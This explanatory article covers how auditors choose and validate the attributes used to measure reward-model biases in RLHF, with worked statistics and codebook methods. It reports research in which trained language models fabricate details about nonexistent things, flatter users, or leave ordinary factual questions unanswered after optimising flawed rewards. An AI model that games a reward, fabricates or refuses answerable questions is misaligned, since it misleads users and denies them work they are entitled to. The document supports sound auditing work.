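# How to choose and validate the attributes used to audit reward models

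## What a reward model audit measures, and what its attribute list decides

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, which estimates how much people would like the answer. Developers of language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. The reward model replaces human graders because even a small training run produces hundreds of thousands of answers, too many for people to read.

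A reward model is an imperfect replacement for human judgment. Researchers have found reward models that score an answer higher for being long, flattering the user, using bullet points, or containing confident but made-up detail. In an audit, auditors try to find such features and measure how much reward each one adds. They usually start from a list of features to check, and they learn little or nothing about features missing from it. There is no agreed method for making the list.

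### Training on preference pairs

The training data consist of preference pairs. Each pair has two answers to one prompt and a label for the one that a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* that developers write guidelines for these comparisons and crowdworkers interpret them, so a good deal of judgement goes into a label before training starts.

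Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the standard recipe for turning the labels into a score. Developers take a language model, add a small final layer that outputs one number, and adjust the whole so that chosen answers score above rejected ones. The recipe rests on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. For each pair, training pushes down the loss

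loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

where x is the prompt, r is the score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a gap into a probability. If the two answers score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer is two points ahead it falls to 0.13, and if it is two points behind it rises to 2.13. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 4.2 has no meaning on its own.

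A reward model's training loss depends on which answer annotators chose but not on why they chose it, so any feature that tends to accompany chosen answers can earn reward. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection, a common training set for open reward models. When only one answer used list-style formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. A reward model that could use only this feature would minimise its loss on those pairs by adding ln(0.655/0.345), about 0.64 points, for a list. The annotators may have chosen those answers because they were better in other ways, but the model would still add the points to any list.

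### From the reward model to the language model

RLHF usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the original language model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, write out the known optimum of that objective:

probability of y after training ∝ probability of y before training × exp( R(x, y) / β )

Here y is an answer, R is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose two answers were equally likely before training, and one scores 0.2 higher only because it contains a list. With β = 0.1, the ideal trained model produces it e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies the same relation to distortions caused by the annotators' condition while they label. A distortion that shifts the reward gap between two answers by Δr multiplies the odds between them by exp(Δr/β).

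In real training runs, a language model can pick up only a small part of a reward model's preferences. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) planted a preference in a reward model, and only about 17% to 23% of it appeared in the language model after training.

Even so, the effect on behaviour can be large. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, one built on the language model Qwen and one on Llama, that were trained on the same preference pairs and matched for accuracy. Neither could check facts. The Qwen-based one scored invented specifics above honest uncertainty, by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations on the answers of two language models. After training against it, those language models made up details about nonexistent studies, towns and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up modestly from 83% and 95%. The comparison with the Llama-based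 reward model is better evidence. Training against that one cut fabrication to 17% and 30%, but the language models then left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. *BiasReducer* (2026) found that editing biases out of a reward model also changed behaviour, making the language models trained against it less verbose and less sycophantic, meaning less prone to agree with users regardless of whether they are right.

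### The steps of an audit

An auditor names an attribute, detects it in existing answers or produces answers that have it, and then measures its effect on the reward.

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) defines an attribute as a description in words together with a classifier that labels any text as having the feature or not. The word "flattery" alone is not an attribute under this definition, because it leaves open whether a phrase like "Good question!" counts.

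To measure the effect, they use counterfactual pairs: two versions of one answer, edited so that they differ, as far as possible, in a single attribute. One of their prompts asks whether a newspaper had published a correction only on its website. The original answer is a plain statement that the model cannot provide that information. The edited version adds a sentence in which an invented editor-in-chief, Jane Doe, says "That's false." The bias strength of the attribute is the average change in reward over many such pairs:

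bias strength of A = mean of [ R(x, answer with A) − R(x, answer without A) ]

Here is the calculation on three invented pairs, where A is a made-up quotation from a named official.

| Prompt | Reward without A | Reward with A | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the town ban leaf blowers last spring? | 1.2 | 2.0 | +0.8 |
| Has the ferry company confirmed a winter timetable? | 0.5 | 1.6 | +1.1 |
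| Did the museum return the painting? | 2.1 | 1.8 | −0.3 |

The mean is 1.6/3, or about +0.53. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap corresponds to a 63% chance of preferring the version with the quotation. Three pairs are far too few for a real audit, and the mean doesn't show that the quotation lowered the reward in the museum case.

Bias strength also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. When Christian and colleagues scored the same one-word answers with ten reward models, the variance of the scores ranged from below 0.001 in one model to about 12 in another. A bias strength of 0.53 would be very large in the first model and small in the second, so comparing reward models requires standardising their scores first.

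A positive bias strength is not a fault in itself either, since we want correct answers to score higher. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy call an attribute a bias only if it raises the reward and a judge, in their case a language model comparing the two versions, prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues used human judges instead. Their reward models strongly favoured list formatting but disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked the lists too. For vagueness and jargon, the models disagreed with the majority in more than 50% of pairs.

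### Edited answers and natural answers

A correlational audit uses natural answers instead of edited ones. The auditor marks which attributes each answer has, then regresses the reward, or the human preference, on those attributes. Each attribute's coefficient is its apparent contribution to the reward with the other listed attributes held constant. If the list has only one attribute, the coefficient is the average reward of answers that have the attribute minus the average reward of answers that lack it.

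*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains how this can go wrong. Suppose the attribute is positive sentiment, and the negative answers in the sample also happen to contain more typos. The difference in averages then includes the effect of the typos, and it can be large even if sentiment has no effect on the reward. Adding typos to the regression would help, but the auditor would have to think of them first. Across several leading reward models, Reber and colleagues got much larger effects for length from simple averages than from edited answers, and they suspect that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the simpler method. Lamparth and colleagues stress that regression coefficients also depend on the feature list and the answers as well as the reward model, so a different set of answers yields different coefficients for the same reward model.

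Editing can also mislead, because a language model asked to change one attribute will often change others. In one test, the attribute was whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect the reward. A review that started with a vowel and was full of typos scored −7.6. The rewrite started with a consonant, but it also corrected the spelling, and it scored −5.6. Comparing only these two scores would suggest that the opening vowel lowered the score by two points. The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite so that it has the original attribute again, then compare the two rewrites, which are both free of typos. Both scored −5.6, so the measured effect was zero. This correction works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and their effect on the reward does not depend on the attribute.

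Neither design replaces the other. Editing answers gives better evidence of cause and works even for rare attributes. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found quotations of the Jane Doe kind in 1.6% of natural answers, so a correlational audit of a thousand answers would include about sixteen examples, while a rewriter can produce as many as the auditor wants. But edited answers can't show how often an attribute occurs in practice or whether training will lead a language model to adopt it. The same researchers found a reward model that often scored answers higher when they had triple spaces between words, which none of their natural answers had, and they concede that a language model may never pick up such a bias. Natural answers do provide this kind of information. The 65.5% figure for lists came from a correlational analysis of training data and could not have come from rewriting answers.

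### An audit that passes the wrong model

Suppose the hypothetical reward model that adds 0.53 points for a made-up quotation adds nothing for length or bold text. An auditor who tests only length and bold text makes hundreds of careful counterfactual pairs, correctly finds that both bias strengths are near zero, and passes the model. The language model trained against it may still learn to invent officials to quote.

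A correlational audit with the same list could do worse. Suppose 40% of long answers contain an invented quotation, compared with 10% of short ones, and bold text is equally common in both. Long answers will then score about 0.16 points higher on average (0.53 × 0.30), and the auditor will report a length bias that does not exist. The developer might respond with a length penalty, which would leave the reward for invented quotations in place. When Lamparth and colleagues added a length penalty to a real training run, the answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, which did not happen without the penalty.

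Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found a real case close to the invented one in a reward model that ranked first on a leading benchmark at the time. On questions about made-up events, adding subtly false details to an answer raised its reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred the version with the false details in only 16% of pairs. They checked this attribute because their automated search had found a narrower one, unsourced quotations.

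Longer lists of surface features do not necessarily solve the problem. Wang, Du and colleagues wrote eight automatic edits, each removing one behaviour, such as formatting, disclaimers or closing summaries. Together these explained 6% to 30% of the excess reward, which is the reward their language models had gained without a matching gain in quality. Adding length raised the share to at most half. To show that invented specifics were rewarded, they had to write a separate set of questions about things that do not exist.

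Sometimes an item gets onto the list by luck. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an investigation into its models' verbal tics after the launch of GPT-5.1. Investigators checked the word "goblin" only because a safety researcher had seen it a few times and asked them to include it. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. Staff later traced the habit to a reward signal (not necessarily a reward model in the strict sense) meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score outputs with "goblin" or "gremlin" above outputs for the same task without them. Further searching added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list.

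Christian and colleagues came close to auditing a reward model without an attribute list. They took the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the model's vocabulary, up to about 256,000 of them, as the answer. The rankings exposed low scores for words that refer to minority groups, which few auditors would have thought to test on such a prompt. But exhaustive scoring is feasible only for one-token answers, and someone still has to examine the ranking and name the pattern.

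### Judging a list

Social scientists have long faced the same problem when sorting interviews or news articles by theme, and their terms apply here. A codebook is a written list of codes, here attributes, with a definition, rules for when it applies, and examples for each. Saturation is the point at which reading more material yields few or no new codes. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent coding of the same texts gives the same result. A common measure of it is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects the observed disagreement for chance. Validity is the degree to which a measure captures what it is named for. If coders asked to mark "flattering" answers all mark the ones with exclamation marks instead, reliability is high but validity is poor.

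Auditors of reward models can build an attribute list in four ways. They can fix the attributes in advance from theory and earlier findings, or have people read answers and build a codebook. They can also ask a language model to propose attributes and then test each one against the reward model. Finally, they can learn the attributes statistically from preference data and name them afterwards.

The same questions apply to all four. Is the list complete, or does the reward model respond to something not on it? Can people or models detect each attribute consistently? Would a different team, or a different language model, produce the same list? When an attribute changes the reward, is the reward model responding to what the attribute's name describes, or to something correlated with it?

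## Attributes fixed in advance from theory and earlier findings

An auditor can choose the attributes, and write the edits or measurements for them, before scoring any answers. The choices are based on biases that earlier researchers found in other models, or on a guess about what preference training is likely to teach.

### What a fixed list makes possible

The best argument for fixing attributes in advance is that it lets auditors compare reward models on the same tests. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applied the same ten edits to 26 reward models. Five edits change the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, putting stray spaces around punctuation, appending a meaningless username, appending a meaningless web link, or introducing typos. The other five change the answers by swapping in synonyms, adding length, adding Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and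 lists), translating the text, or combining translation with extra length and formatting.

For each pair of answers, the researchers computed the reward model's confidence in the better one, σ(r(better) − r(worse)), before and after the edit. The effect size is

effect = mean drop in confidence / standard deviation of the drops

An average drop in confidence of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.12 gives an effect of 0.5. A negative effect means confidence rose. Three of the 26 models are successive Skywork releases that share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B. They scored as follows on chat questions.

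| Edit to the answers | First release | Version 0.2 | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Synonyms | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Markdown formatting | 0.23 | 0.26 | −0.49 |

The weakness to Markdown was gone by V2, but the other two remained. An auditor who wrote a new list of attributes for each release could not have made that comparison.

The questions have to stay fixed as well as the list of attributes, because an attribute's effect can depend on the questions. Translation had a large effect on Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B with chat questions (0.74) and almost none with mathematics (0.04). *BiasReducer* ranks seven attributes by their influence on a reward model's scores, and the rankings differed between datasets. For one Skywork model, sycophancy came first on one benchmark and length on another.

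With a fixed list, the auditor also knows how many tests there are and can correct for that number. If a reward model responds to none of ten attributes, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Zang and colleagues adapt a standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. With L tests and a target share α, the auditor finds the largest k for which at least k p-values are no greater than αk/L, and reports the attributes with those p-values.

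Suppose the six smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.031 and 0.045. All six pass a plain 0.05 cut-off. With limits that rise with rank and α = 0.05, only the first four pass. The fourth is below its limit of 0.020, but the fifth is above 0.025 and the sixth is above 0.030. Zang and colleagues also divide each limit by an estimate of the probability that the edit has no effect. If that estimate is 0.5 for the answer edits, their limits double. This is meant to find more real effects when they cluster in one group of edits.

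The correction needs the true value of L, which counts every attribute tried. An auditor who tried forty attributes and reported only the ten most interesting would be wrong to set L to ten. Even with the correct count, isolated significant results deserve little weight, because 26 models and ten edits make 260 tests, and about 13 would have p-values below 0.05 by chance if no edit had any effect. The translation result deserves more weight because translation significantly lowered confidence in 22 of the 26 models on chat questions.

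A short, settled list also leaves time to build each edit carefully and publish it, so that other people can find its faults. For example, Zang and colleagues print a sample length edit in which the original answer correctly works out that a date falls on a Tuesday, but the longer version says Wednesday. A reward model that scored the longer version lower might be responding to the error rather than the length. Bharadwaj and colleagues print identical instructions for removing structure from an answer and for removing flattery. This may be a mistake only in the appendix, but if they used the instructions as printed, the structure pairs did not isolate structure.

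Finally, auditors can base a list on what a developer has promised its users. A company that says its assistant won't flatter people has a reason to test every reward model for flattery, even if the latest search didn't find it. None of the lists discussed here is based on such promises, though they seem a sensible place to start.

### Five features, judged by models and by people

Bharadwaj and colleagues chose five features common in text written by language models: length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They cited earlier studies for length, structure and sycophancy, but mainly proposed mechanisms for jargon and vagueness. A model might learn to treat technical terms as a sign of quality if preferred answers happen to contain them, and annotators may penalise vague statements less because such statements are hard to prove wrong.

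They used 100 questions per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon were single sentences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. Each sycophancy question expressed an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" The vagueness questions were about research on language processing, where a vague answer is plainly worse. GPT-4o wrote each answer, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove the feature, following the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues.

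Four reward models, all trained on the Skywork collection, scored the two versions. Three language models also judged them, and three people voted on each pair. The voters were paid crowdworkers, except for vagueness, where the researchers voted because the questions needed expertise. The researchers knew what they were testing, which somewhat weakens the vagueness comparison.

The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did. They chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the vaguer version in about 61% of pairs, far more often than people did. They chose the more sycophantic answer at close to the human rate of about 50%, while the language-model judges chose it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

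Jargon is unusual because reward models' excess preference for it shows up only in comparison with people. The models chose the jargon-heavy version in 47.5% of pairs, which on its own suggests no preference for jargon, but people chose it in only 20.9%.

Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. Some of this probably reflects disagreement among the human raters. The researchers measured rater agreement by dropping ties and full splits, then counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3. Three people choosing at random would score roughly 71% to 75%, depending on how often they called a tie. The raters scored 71.9% on length and 74.1% on sycophancy, compared with 85.7% on vagueness. They leaned towards shorter answers overall but hardly agreed about which ones, so the gap between 60.1% and 33.7% is better evidence of a length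 bias than the models' disagreement with the majority on individual pairs.

### The link to training data

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the source of these preferences in the Skywork training pairs. The imbalance was large for lists (65.5%) but small for jargon. When only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. By the earlier calculation, that corresponds to about 0.18 points of reward, compared with 0.64 for a list.

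On the exaggerated pairs, the correlation between having more of a feature and winning the comparison averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward model. The researchers suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data. This explanation fits the results for structure and jargon, but it fits those for length less well, because the correlation between length and human choice was about the same in the training pairs as in the edited pairs, where people usually preferred the shorter answer.

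Retraining gives more direct evidence that data can shift these preferences. The researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added an exaggerated form of it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such examples per feature. For structure and jargon, they also mixed in some ordinary pairs. The share of pairs in which the models chose the vaguer version fell by 29.8 percentage points, and the share in which they chose the version with more jargon fell by 25.8. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points on vagueness and 17.0 on jargon.

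On structure and sycophancy, which the models had initially favoured no more than people did, disagreement rose by 4.7 and 3.8 points. Both changes are within the margin of error, but the researchers attribute them to overcorrection. A developer who penalises everything on a list of suspected biases may remove preferences that people share.

### One word, several measurements

Bharadwaj et al. and Zang et al. both tested version 0.2 of the Skywork model from the table above, and both included length among their attributes. In Bharadwaj et al., it was one of four models that together chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. Zang et al. found that adding length barely changed the model's confidence (−0.04, not significant).

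These results don't conflict. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the scores of a long and a short version of the same answer. Zang and colleagues tested whether the model could still distinguish a better answer from a worse one after the edit. If adding length raises both answers' scores by one point, the gap between them stays the same, and so does the model's confidence. The second method then finds no weakness, however much length raises the scores.

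In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) present MRMBench, a benchmark that covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took harmlessness from PKU-SafeRLHF and the other five dimensions from HelpSteer, two existing datasets whose answers already carried these labels. They merged the original four or five grades into two for an easy version of the test and three for a hard one.

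A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long vector h, and its final layer multiplies h by a set of weights to give the reward. Huo and colleagues froze the model and trained a separate classifier to predict each label from h. High accuracy shows that h contains information about an attribute such as verbosity, but not that the reward depends on it. For example, if h = (2, 5) and the reward weights are (1, 0), the reward is 2 whatever the second number is, but a classifier can still use that number to predict the label.

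The best reward model in their main comparison averaged 79.6% on the easy version, and no model ranked high on all six dimensions. Some scores are hard to interpret. Five reward models of quite different sizes scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. This could mean the classifier gave nearly every answer the more common label, although the researchers say they balanced the labels.

*BiasReducer* aims to change the reward, so it needs a measurement inside the model that it can act on. It covers seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It trains a variant of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a vector as a few active features, and reserves one feature for each attribute. It uses simple text measures, such as word count for length, to train each feature to track its attribute. For every attribute except hedging,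 it also uses edited answers to set which direction of the feature means "more".

The reserved features moved in the right direction in 99% of controlled edits. Their average correlation with the text measures on new data was 0.55, about twice what the researchers got by training an ordinary sparse autoencoder and picking the best-matching feature afterwards. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation unexplained, so a correction labelled "confidence" changes a feature that is only loosely related to the text's measured confidence.

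Zang and colleagues checked whether their scores predict what happens in training, as did Huo and colleagues. Zang and colleagues trained two language models against each of ten reward models, one under ordinary conditions and one with the edits mixed in. The more vulnerable the reward model, the worse the language model trained with the edits did against the other, with a rank correlation of −0.88. The change in the reward model's accuracy under the same edits was a much weaker predictor (−0.26). Huo and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between MRMBench accuracy and the quality of the trained language model, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench, a widely used benchmark.

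Both designs make the result look stronger than it is. Zang and colleagues picked five low-risk and five high-risk reward models, and leaving out those in between tends to strengthen a correlation. Huo and colleagues made their ten models by varying the training data from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, so more data could have improved both numbers without one depending on the other.

### The four lists side by side

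| | Bharadwaj and colleagues | Zang and colleagues | Huo and colleagues | *BiasReducer* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A longer rewrite, with nothing else changed | A longer rewrite with more detail and structure | Not listed | Word count; longer and shorter rewrites |
| Verbosity | Same as length | Not listed | Dataset label, from succinct to verbose | Needless detail or repetition |
| Formatting | Lists | Markdown | Not listed | Markdown and styling; emoji and exclamation marks |
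| Technical language | Jargon | Not listed | Complexity, from basic to expert | Not listed |
| Agreement with the user | Sycophancy | Not listed | Not listed | Sycophancy |
| Certainty | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Confidence; hedging |
| Specificity | Vagueness | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Wording and language | Not listed | Synonyms; translation, with or without formatting | Not listed | Not listed |
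| Noise in the prompt | Not listed | Five edits | Not listed | Not listed |
| Quality and safety | Not listed | Not listed | Harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence | Not listed |
| What the score means | How often models and people choose the exaggerated version | Loss of confidence in the better answer | Whether the model's vector contains the label | How strongly the reward varies with a learned feature |
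| Reason for the choice | Earlier studies for three features, a proposed mechanism for two | Earlier studies for eight of ten edits | Labels already existed | Earlier studies, including the five-feature one |

No attribute appears on all four lists. Length comes closest if verbosity counts as length, but the table shows why it shouldn't automatically. An answer can be long because it is full of useful detail, or repeat itself even though it is short. Jargon and complexity are also distinct, though they seem similar, because an answer can explain a difficult idea in plain words.

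The papers argue at most that each attribute on their lists deserves a place, and none argues that its list is the right one. Even lists with similar purposes differ. JudgeBiasBench, one of the benchmarks on which *BiasReducer* tests its method, covers length, authority, beauty, assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment and concreteness. Only length and sycophancy match *BiasReducer*'s seven attributes by name, though assertiveness is probably what *BiasReducer* calls confidence. Authority and sentiment have no obvious counterpart.

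### Known biases and fixed hypotheses

The case against these lists is that they keep confirming biases people already know about. The appearances of length in Bharadwaj et al., Zang et al. and *BiasReducer* are not three independent discoveries, because the first two both cite Singhal et al. (2024) for it and *BiasReducer* cites Bharadwaj et al. Nothing on the four lists would have pointed an auditor specifically to the invented quotations that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy found by open search.

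Huo and colleagues found some evidence that their own list has gaps. They computed typical vectors for the labelled answers on each dimension, then measured how far new answers lay from them. Some answers were far from the typical vectors for all six dimensions, and the researchers suspect that the rewards for these depend on something unlisted. Distance alone is weak evidence, since an unusual topic might also increase it. But when they left such answers out of training, the language model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while leaving out the same number at random gave 54.3%. So distance seems to identify answers with unreliable rewards, though it doesn't show which attribute to add.

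Defenders of fixed lists can reply that a confirmatory test needs a hypothesis chosen beforehand. Suppose a reward model responds to none of 100 attributes. Testing them all at the 5% level will still produce about five significant results, and an auditor who reports only those five will seem to have confirmed five biases. If the auditor had named five attributes in advance and tested only those, the expected number of false findings would have been 0.25. Picking the largest effects after seeing the results also inflates the estimates of their size.

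This is a good reason to settle the list before the test, but not to draw it only from earlier findings. A hypothesis can come from anywhere, including an earlier look at the same reward model, as long as the auditor tests it on fresh answers. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results support a broader list, because reward models disagreed with people most on jargon and vagueness, the two features for which the researchers cited no earlier study.

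Keeping one list for years also has a drawback, because developers can train against it. Training on about a thousand examples cut the preference for vagueness by almost 30 points. A reward model trained this way would do well on vagueness in the next audit, regardless of what else it had learned to reward.

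## Attributes coded by people into a codebook

The attributes in the four fixed lists came from earlier studies, suspected mechanisms or existing labels. A qualitative social scientist would instead begin by reading the answers. Qualitative researchers, who analyse interviews and other texts, have long argued that categories should come from close reading of the material, because people who choose the categories beforehand tend to find what they expected. If several people will use the categories, each category also needs a definition clear enough for all of them to apply.

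No published audit of a reward model appears to use an attribute list built this way. Christian and colleagues came close when they read through ranked tokens, as did the OpenAI safety researcher who noticed the goblins, but spotting a pattern is only the first step. The evidence on the later steps comes from other fields, and the worked example below is invented.

### Choosing and reading the answers

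Many information systems researchers build taxonomies with a method from Nickerson and colleagues (2013), which starts by stating the taxonomy's purpose. Someone comparing computers' processing power will record their processors and memory, while someone interested in how people use them will record the interface. For an audit, the purpose might be to list features of an answer that could change its reward. That wording leaves out features of the prompt, which made up half of Zang and colleagues' list.

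The auditor then samples answers, ideally a high-scoring and a low-scoring one for each prompt, because anything common in the high-scoring answers may be just as common in the low-scoring ones. A small sample can miss rare attributes. Made-up quotations, for example, appeared in 1.6% of the natural answers that Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy examined. At that rate, a random sample of 50 answers has a 45% chance of containing none (0.984⁵⁰), and a sample of 200 has a 4% chance. But if an answer takes three minutes to read and code, 200 answers take each coder ten hours.

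The next step is to choose the unit of coding, the piece of text that receives a label. A reward model scores whole answers, so it is natural to label each attribute as present or absent in the whole answer. Coders should still mark the sentence they based the label on, so that they can trace disagreements later.

The unit also affects any measure of agreement. González-Prieto, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reliability in Software Engineering Qualitative Research through Inter-Coder Agreement*, used software that counts characters. Their two coders agreed about an 81-character passage on poor collaboration and disagreed about a 307-character one, so the disagreement carried almost four times the weight of the agreement. They also say that coders agree more easily if someone else marks the passages for them, but may miss things they would have found by choosing passages themselves.

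In open coding, coders read answers without a preset list of attributes and write a short note on anything that might matter. Suppose two coders, Ana and Ben, read the same high-scoring answers separately and make these notes.

| Passage | Ana's note | Ben's note |
|---|---|---|
| "Experts agree that opened paint keeps for about two years." | Which experts? | Sounds certain |
| "Studies show that a cold wash removes most stains just as well." | Vague research | Borrowed authority |
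| "Any electrician will tell you never to run it overnight." | Appeals to a trade | Borrowed authority |
| "This is definitely the best month to prune it." | Very confident | Sounds certain |

They then compare notes and merge labels that describe the same thing. Ana used three labels for what Ben would mostly call borrowed authority. Ben's "sounds certain" covers both the pruning answer, which is confident without citing anyone, and the paint answer, which relies on unnamed experts. An editor could delete "Experts agree that" and the paint claim would be just as firm. A counterfactual pair should change one attribute at a time, so Ana and Ben keep two codes, "unsupported appeal to authority" and "unhedged certainty".

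Coders spend some of such a meeting just settling on wording. Díaz, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Inter-rater Reliability and Agreement in Grounded Theory Studies in Software Engineering*, avoid much of this by having coders work in turn. (Grounded theory is a family of methods for building a theory from texts while still collecting them.) Each coder sees the passages that earlier coders marked and the codes they created, but not which code they gave to which passage. Sharing the codes saves arguments over whether to call one "kids" or "children". Sharing the marked passages draws later coders' attention to whatever the first coder found interesting, though they can add passages of their own. For an audit looking for unexpected attributes, having coders take notes separately is probably worth the longer meeting.

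People can miss attributes when they only read the responses, however many people do the reading. The most striking attribute in Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's work was subtly false detail, and a coder who doesn't check facts will see only a detailed answer.

### Writing an entry that someone else can apply

MacQueen and colleagues (1998) divide a codebook entry into six parts: the code's name, a brief definition, a full definition, guidance on when to use the code, guidance on when not to use it, and examples. The brief definition is a reminder for coders who already know the code. The guidance on when not to use the code is especially useful because coders disagree mostly about borderline cases.

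Ana and Ben's first draft has only a name and one sentence: "The answer cites an authority without support." They each apply it to the same 20 answers, which neither has read before, without seeing the rewards or each other's labels, and they disagree about three of them.

One answer says, "Ask a pharmacist before taking these together." Ana marked it because a pharmacist is an authority. Ben didn't, because the answer doesn't use the pharmacist's opinion to back up a claim. Another answer cites the maintenance section of the user's boiler manual. Ben marked it because he couldn't check the manual. He had read "unsupported" as "unverified", while Ana had read it as "without a source". The last answer says that "Dr Patel recommends ten minutes of stretching". Ana thought a name was enough to identify a source, but Ben pointed out that no reader could tell which Dr Patel it was.

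They settle all three cases and write the rules into the entry.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Code | Unsupported appeal to authority |
| Brief definition | Backs a claim with an authority that the reader cannot trace. |
| Full definition | The answer presents experts, a profession, an institution or research as a reason to believe a claim or follow advice, but gives too little detail for a reader to find the source. The claim itself may be true or false. |
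| When to use it | Mark the answer if at least one sentence fits. Common wordings include "experts agree", "studies show" and "doctors recommend". A surname with no role, workplace or document also fits. |
| When not to use it | Do not mark an answer for naming a source that a reader could look up. If you suspect that the source is invented, use "possibly invented source". Do not mark an answer for suggesting that the user consult an expert, or for repeating an authority that the user mentioned. |
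| Examples | Fits: "Experts agree that opened paint keeps for about two years." Near miss: "Ask a pharmacist before taking these together." This mentions an authority but does not use one to back a claim. |

An answer that gives the name, position and newspaper of Jane Doe, the invented editor-in-chief in Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's example, belongs under "possibly invented source", not this entry. The two codes are separate because anyone can recognise "experts agree" from the text alone, but finding out whether an editor exists takes a search. If one entry covered both, agreement between coders would depend partly on how much checking each of them did.

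Discussion can also lead coders to agree for bad reasons, such as a junior coder deferring to a senior one. Coders should therefore record their labels before they meet, then log each disagreement and how they settled it.

After revising the entry, Ana and Ben apply it to a new batch of answers. Reusing the original 20 would mostly test whether they remembered the discussion. If new disagreements appear, they revise the entry again and code another new batch.

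The finished codebook entry also makes the counterfactual pair easier to write. The editor removes "Experts agree that" from the paint answer, changes nothing else, and checks that the original fits the entry and the edited version does not. "Unsupported appeal to authority" remains a candidate attribute until someone scores such pairs with the reward model.

### Two teams that repeated the loop

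Both software engineering guides include a worked example with figures. They measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement, and treat 0.8 as high enough to proceed.

González-Prieto and colleagues used interviews from 30 companies to study why companies adopt DevOps, a way of working that joins software development with day-to-day operations. One researcher took broad groups of codes from the literature, read the transcripts line by line to create the codes within each group, marked the passages to be coded, and wrote instructions. Two other researchers then applied the codebook. They could note problems but could not change or reinterpret a code while coding. Another member of the team calculated the agreement between these two.

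The coders worked through the 30 interviews in batches because a low agreement score at the end would have meant recoding all of them. After 19 interviews, agreement (alpha) was only 0.67, so the codebook's author clarified the definitions and corrected the earlier coding to match. On the remaining 11 interviews, alpha was 0.905.

Three coders in Díaz and colleagues' study developed a codebook while coding 27 sets of written answers about combining DevOps with edge computing, which means processing data close to where devices collect it. The first coder created 29 codes from six documents, and the other two brought the total to 40, in seven groups. Agreement between the coders, measured by alpha, was 0.56. The main problem was that the codes in one group, about what a system does, overlapped in meaning. The coders met, clarified those codes and dropped one. On the next six documents, they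 reached an alpha of 0.80 and added eight codes. They then narrowed the codebook to the 29 codes that mattered most to their theory and applied them to six further documents.

| Team | Material | Codes | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| González-Prieto and colleagues | 19 interviews | 35 | 0.67 |
| González-Prieto and colleagues | 11 new interviews | Revised codebook | 0.905 |
| Díaz and colleagues | 6 documents | 29, rising to 40 | 0.56 |
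| Díaz and colleagues | 6 new documents | 39, rising to 47 | 0.80 |
| Díaz and colleagues | 6 new documents | 29 selected, rising to 38 | 0.80 |

Agreement improved after both teams revised their codebooks, but neither case shows how much of the gain came from the revision. The later documents may have been easier to code, and the coders had more practice by then. A team could measure the revision's effect by having two pairs of coders code the same documents, one pair with the old codebook and the other with the new one.

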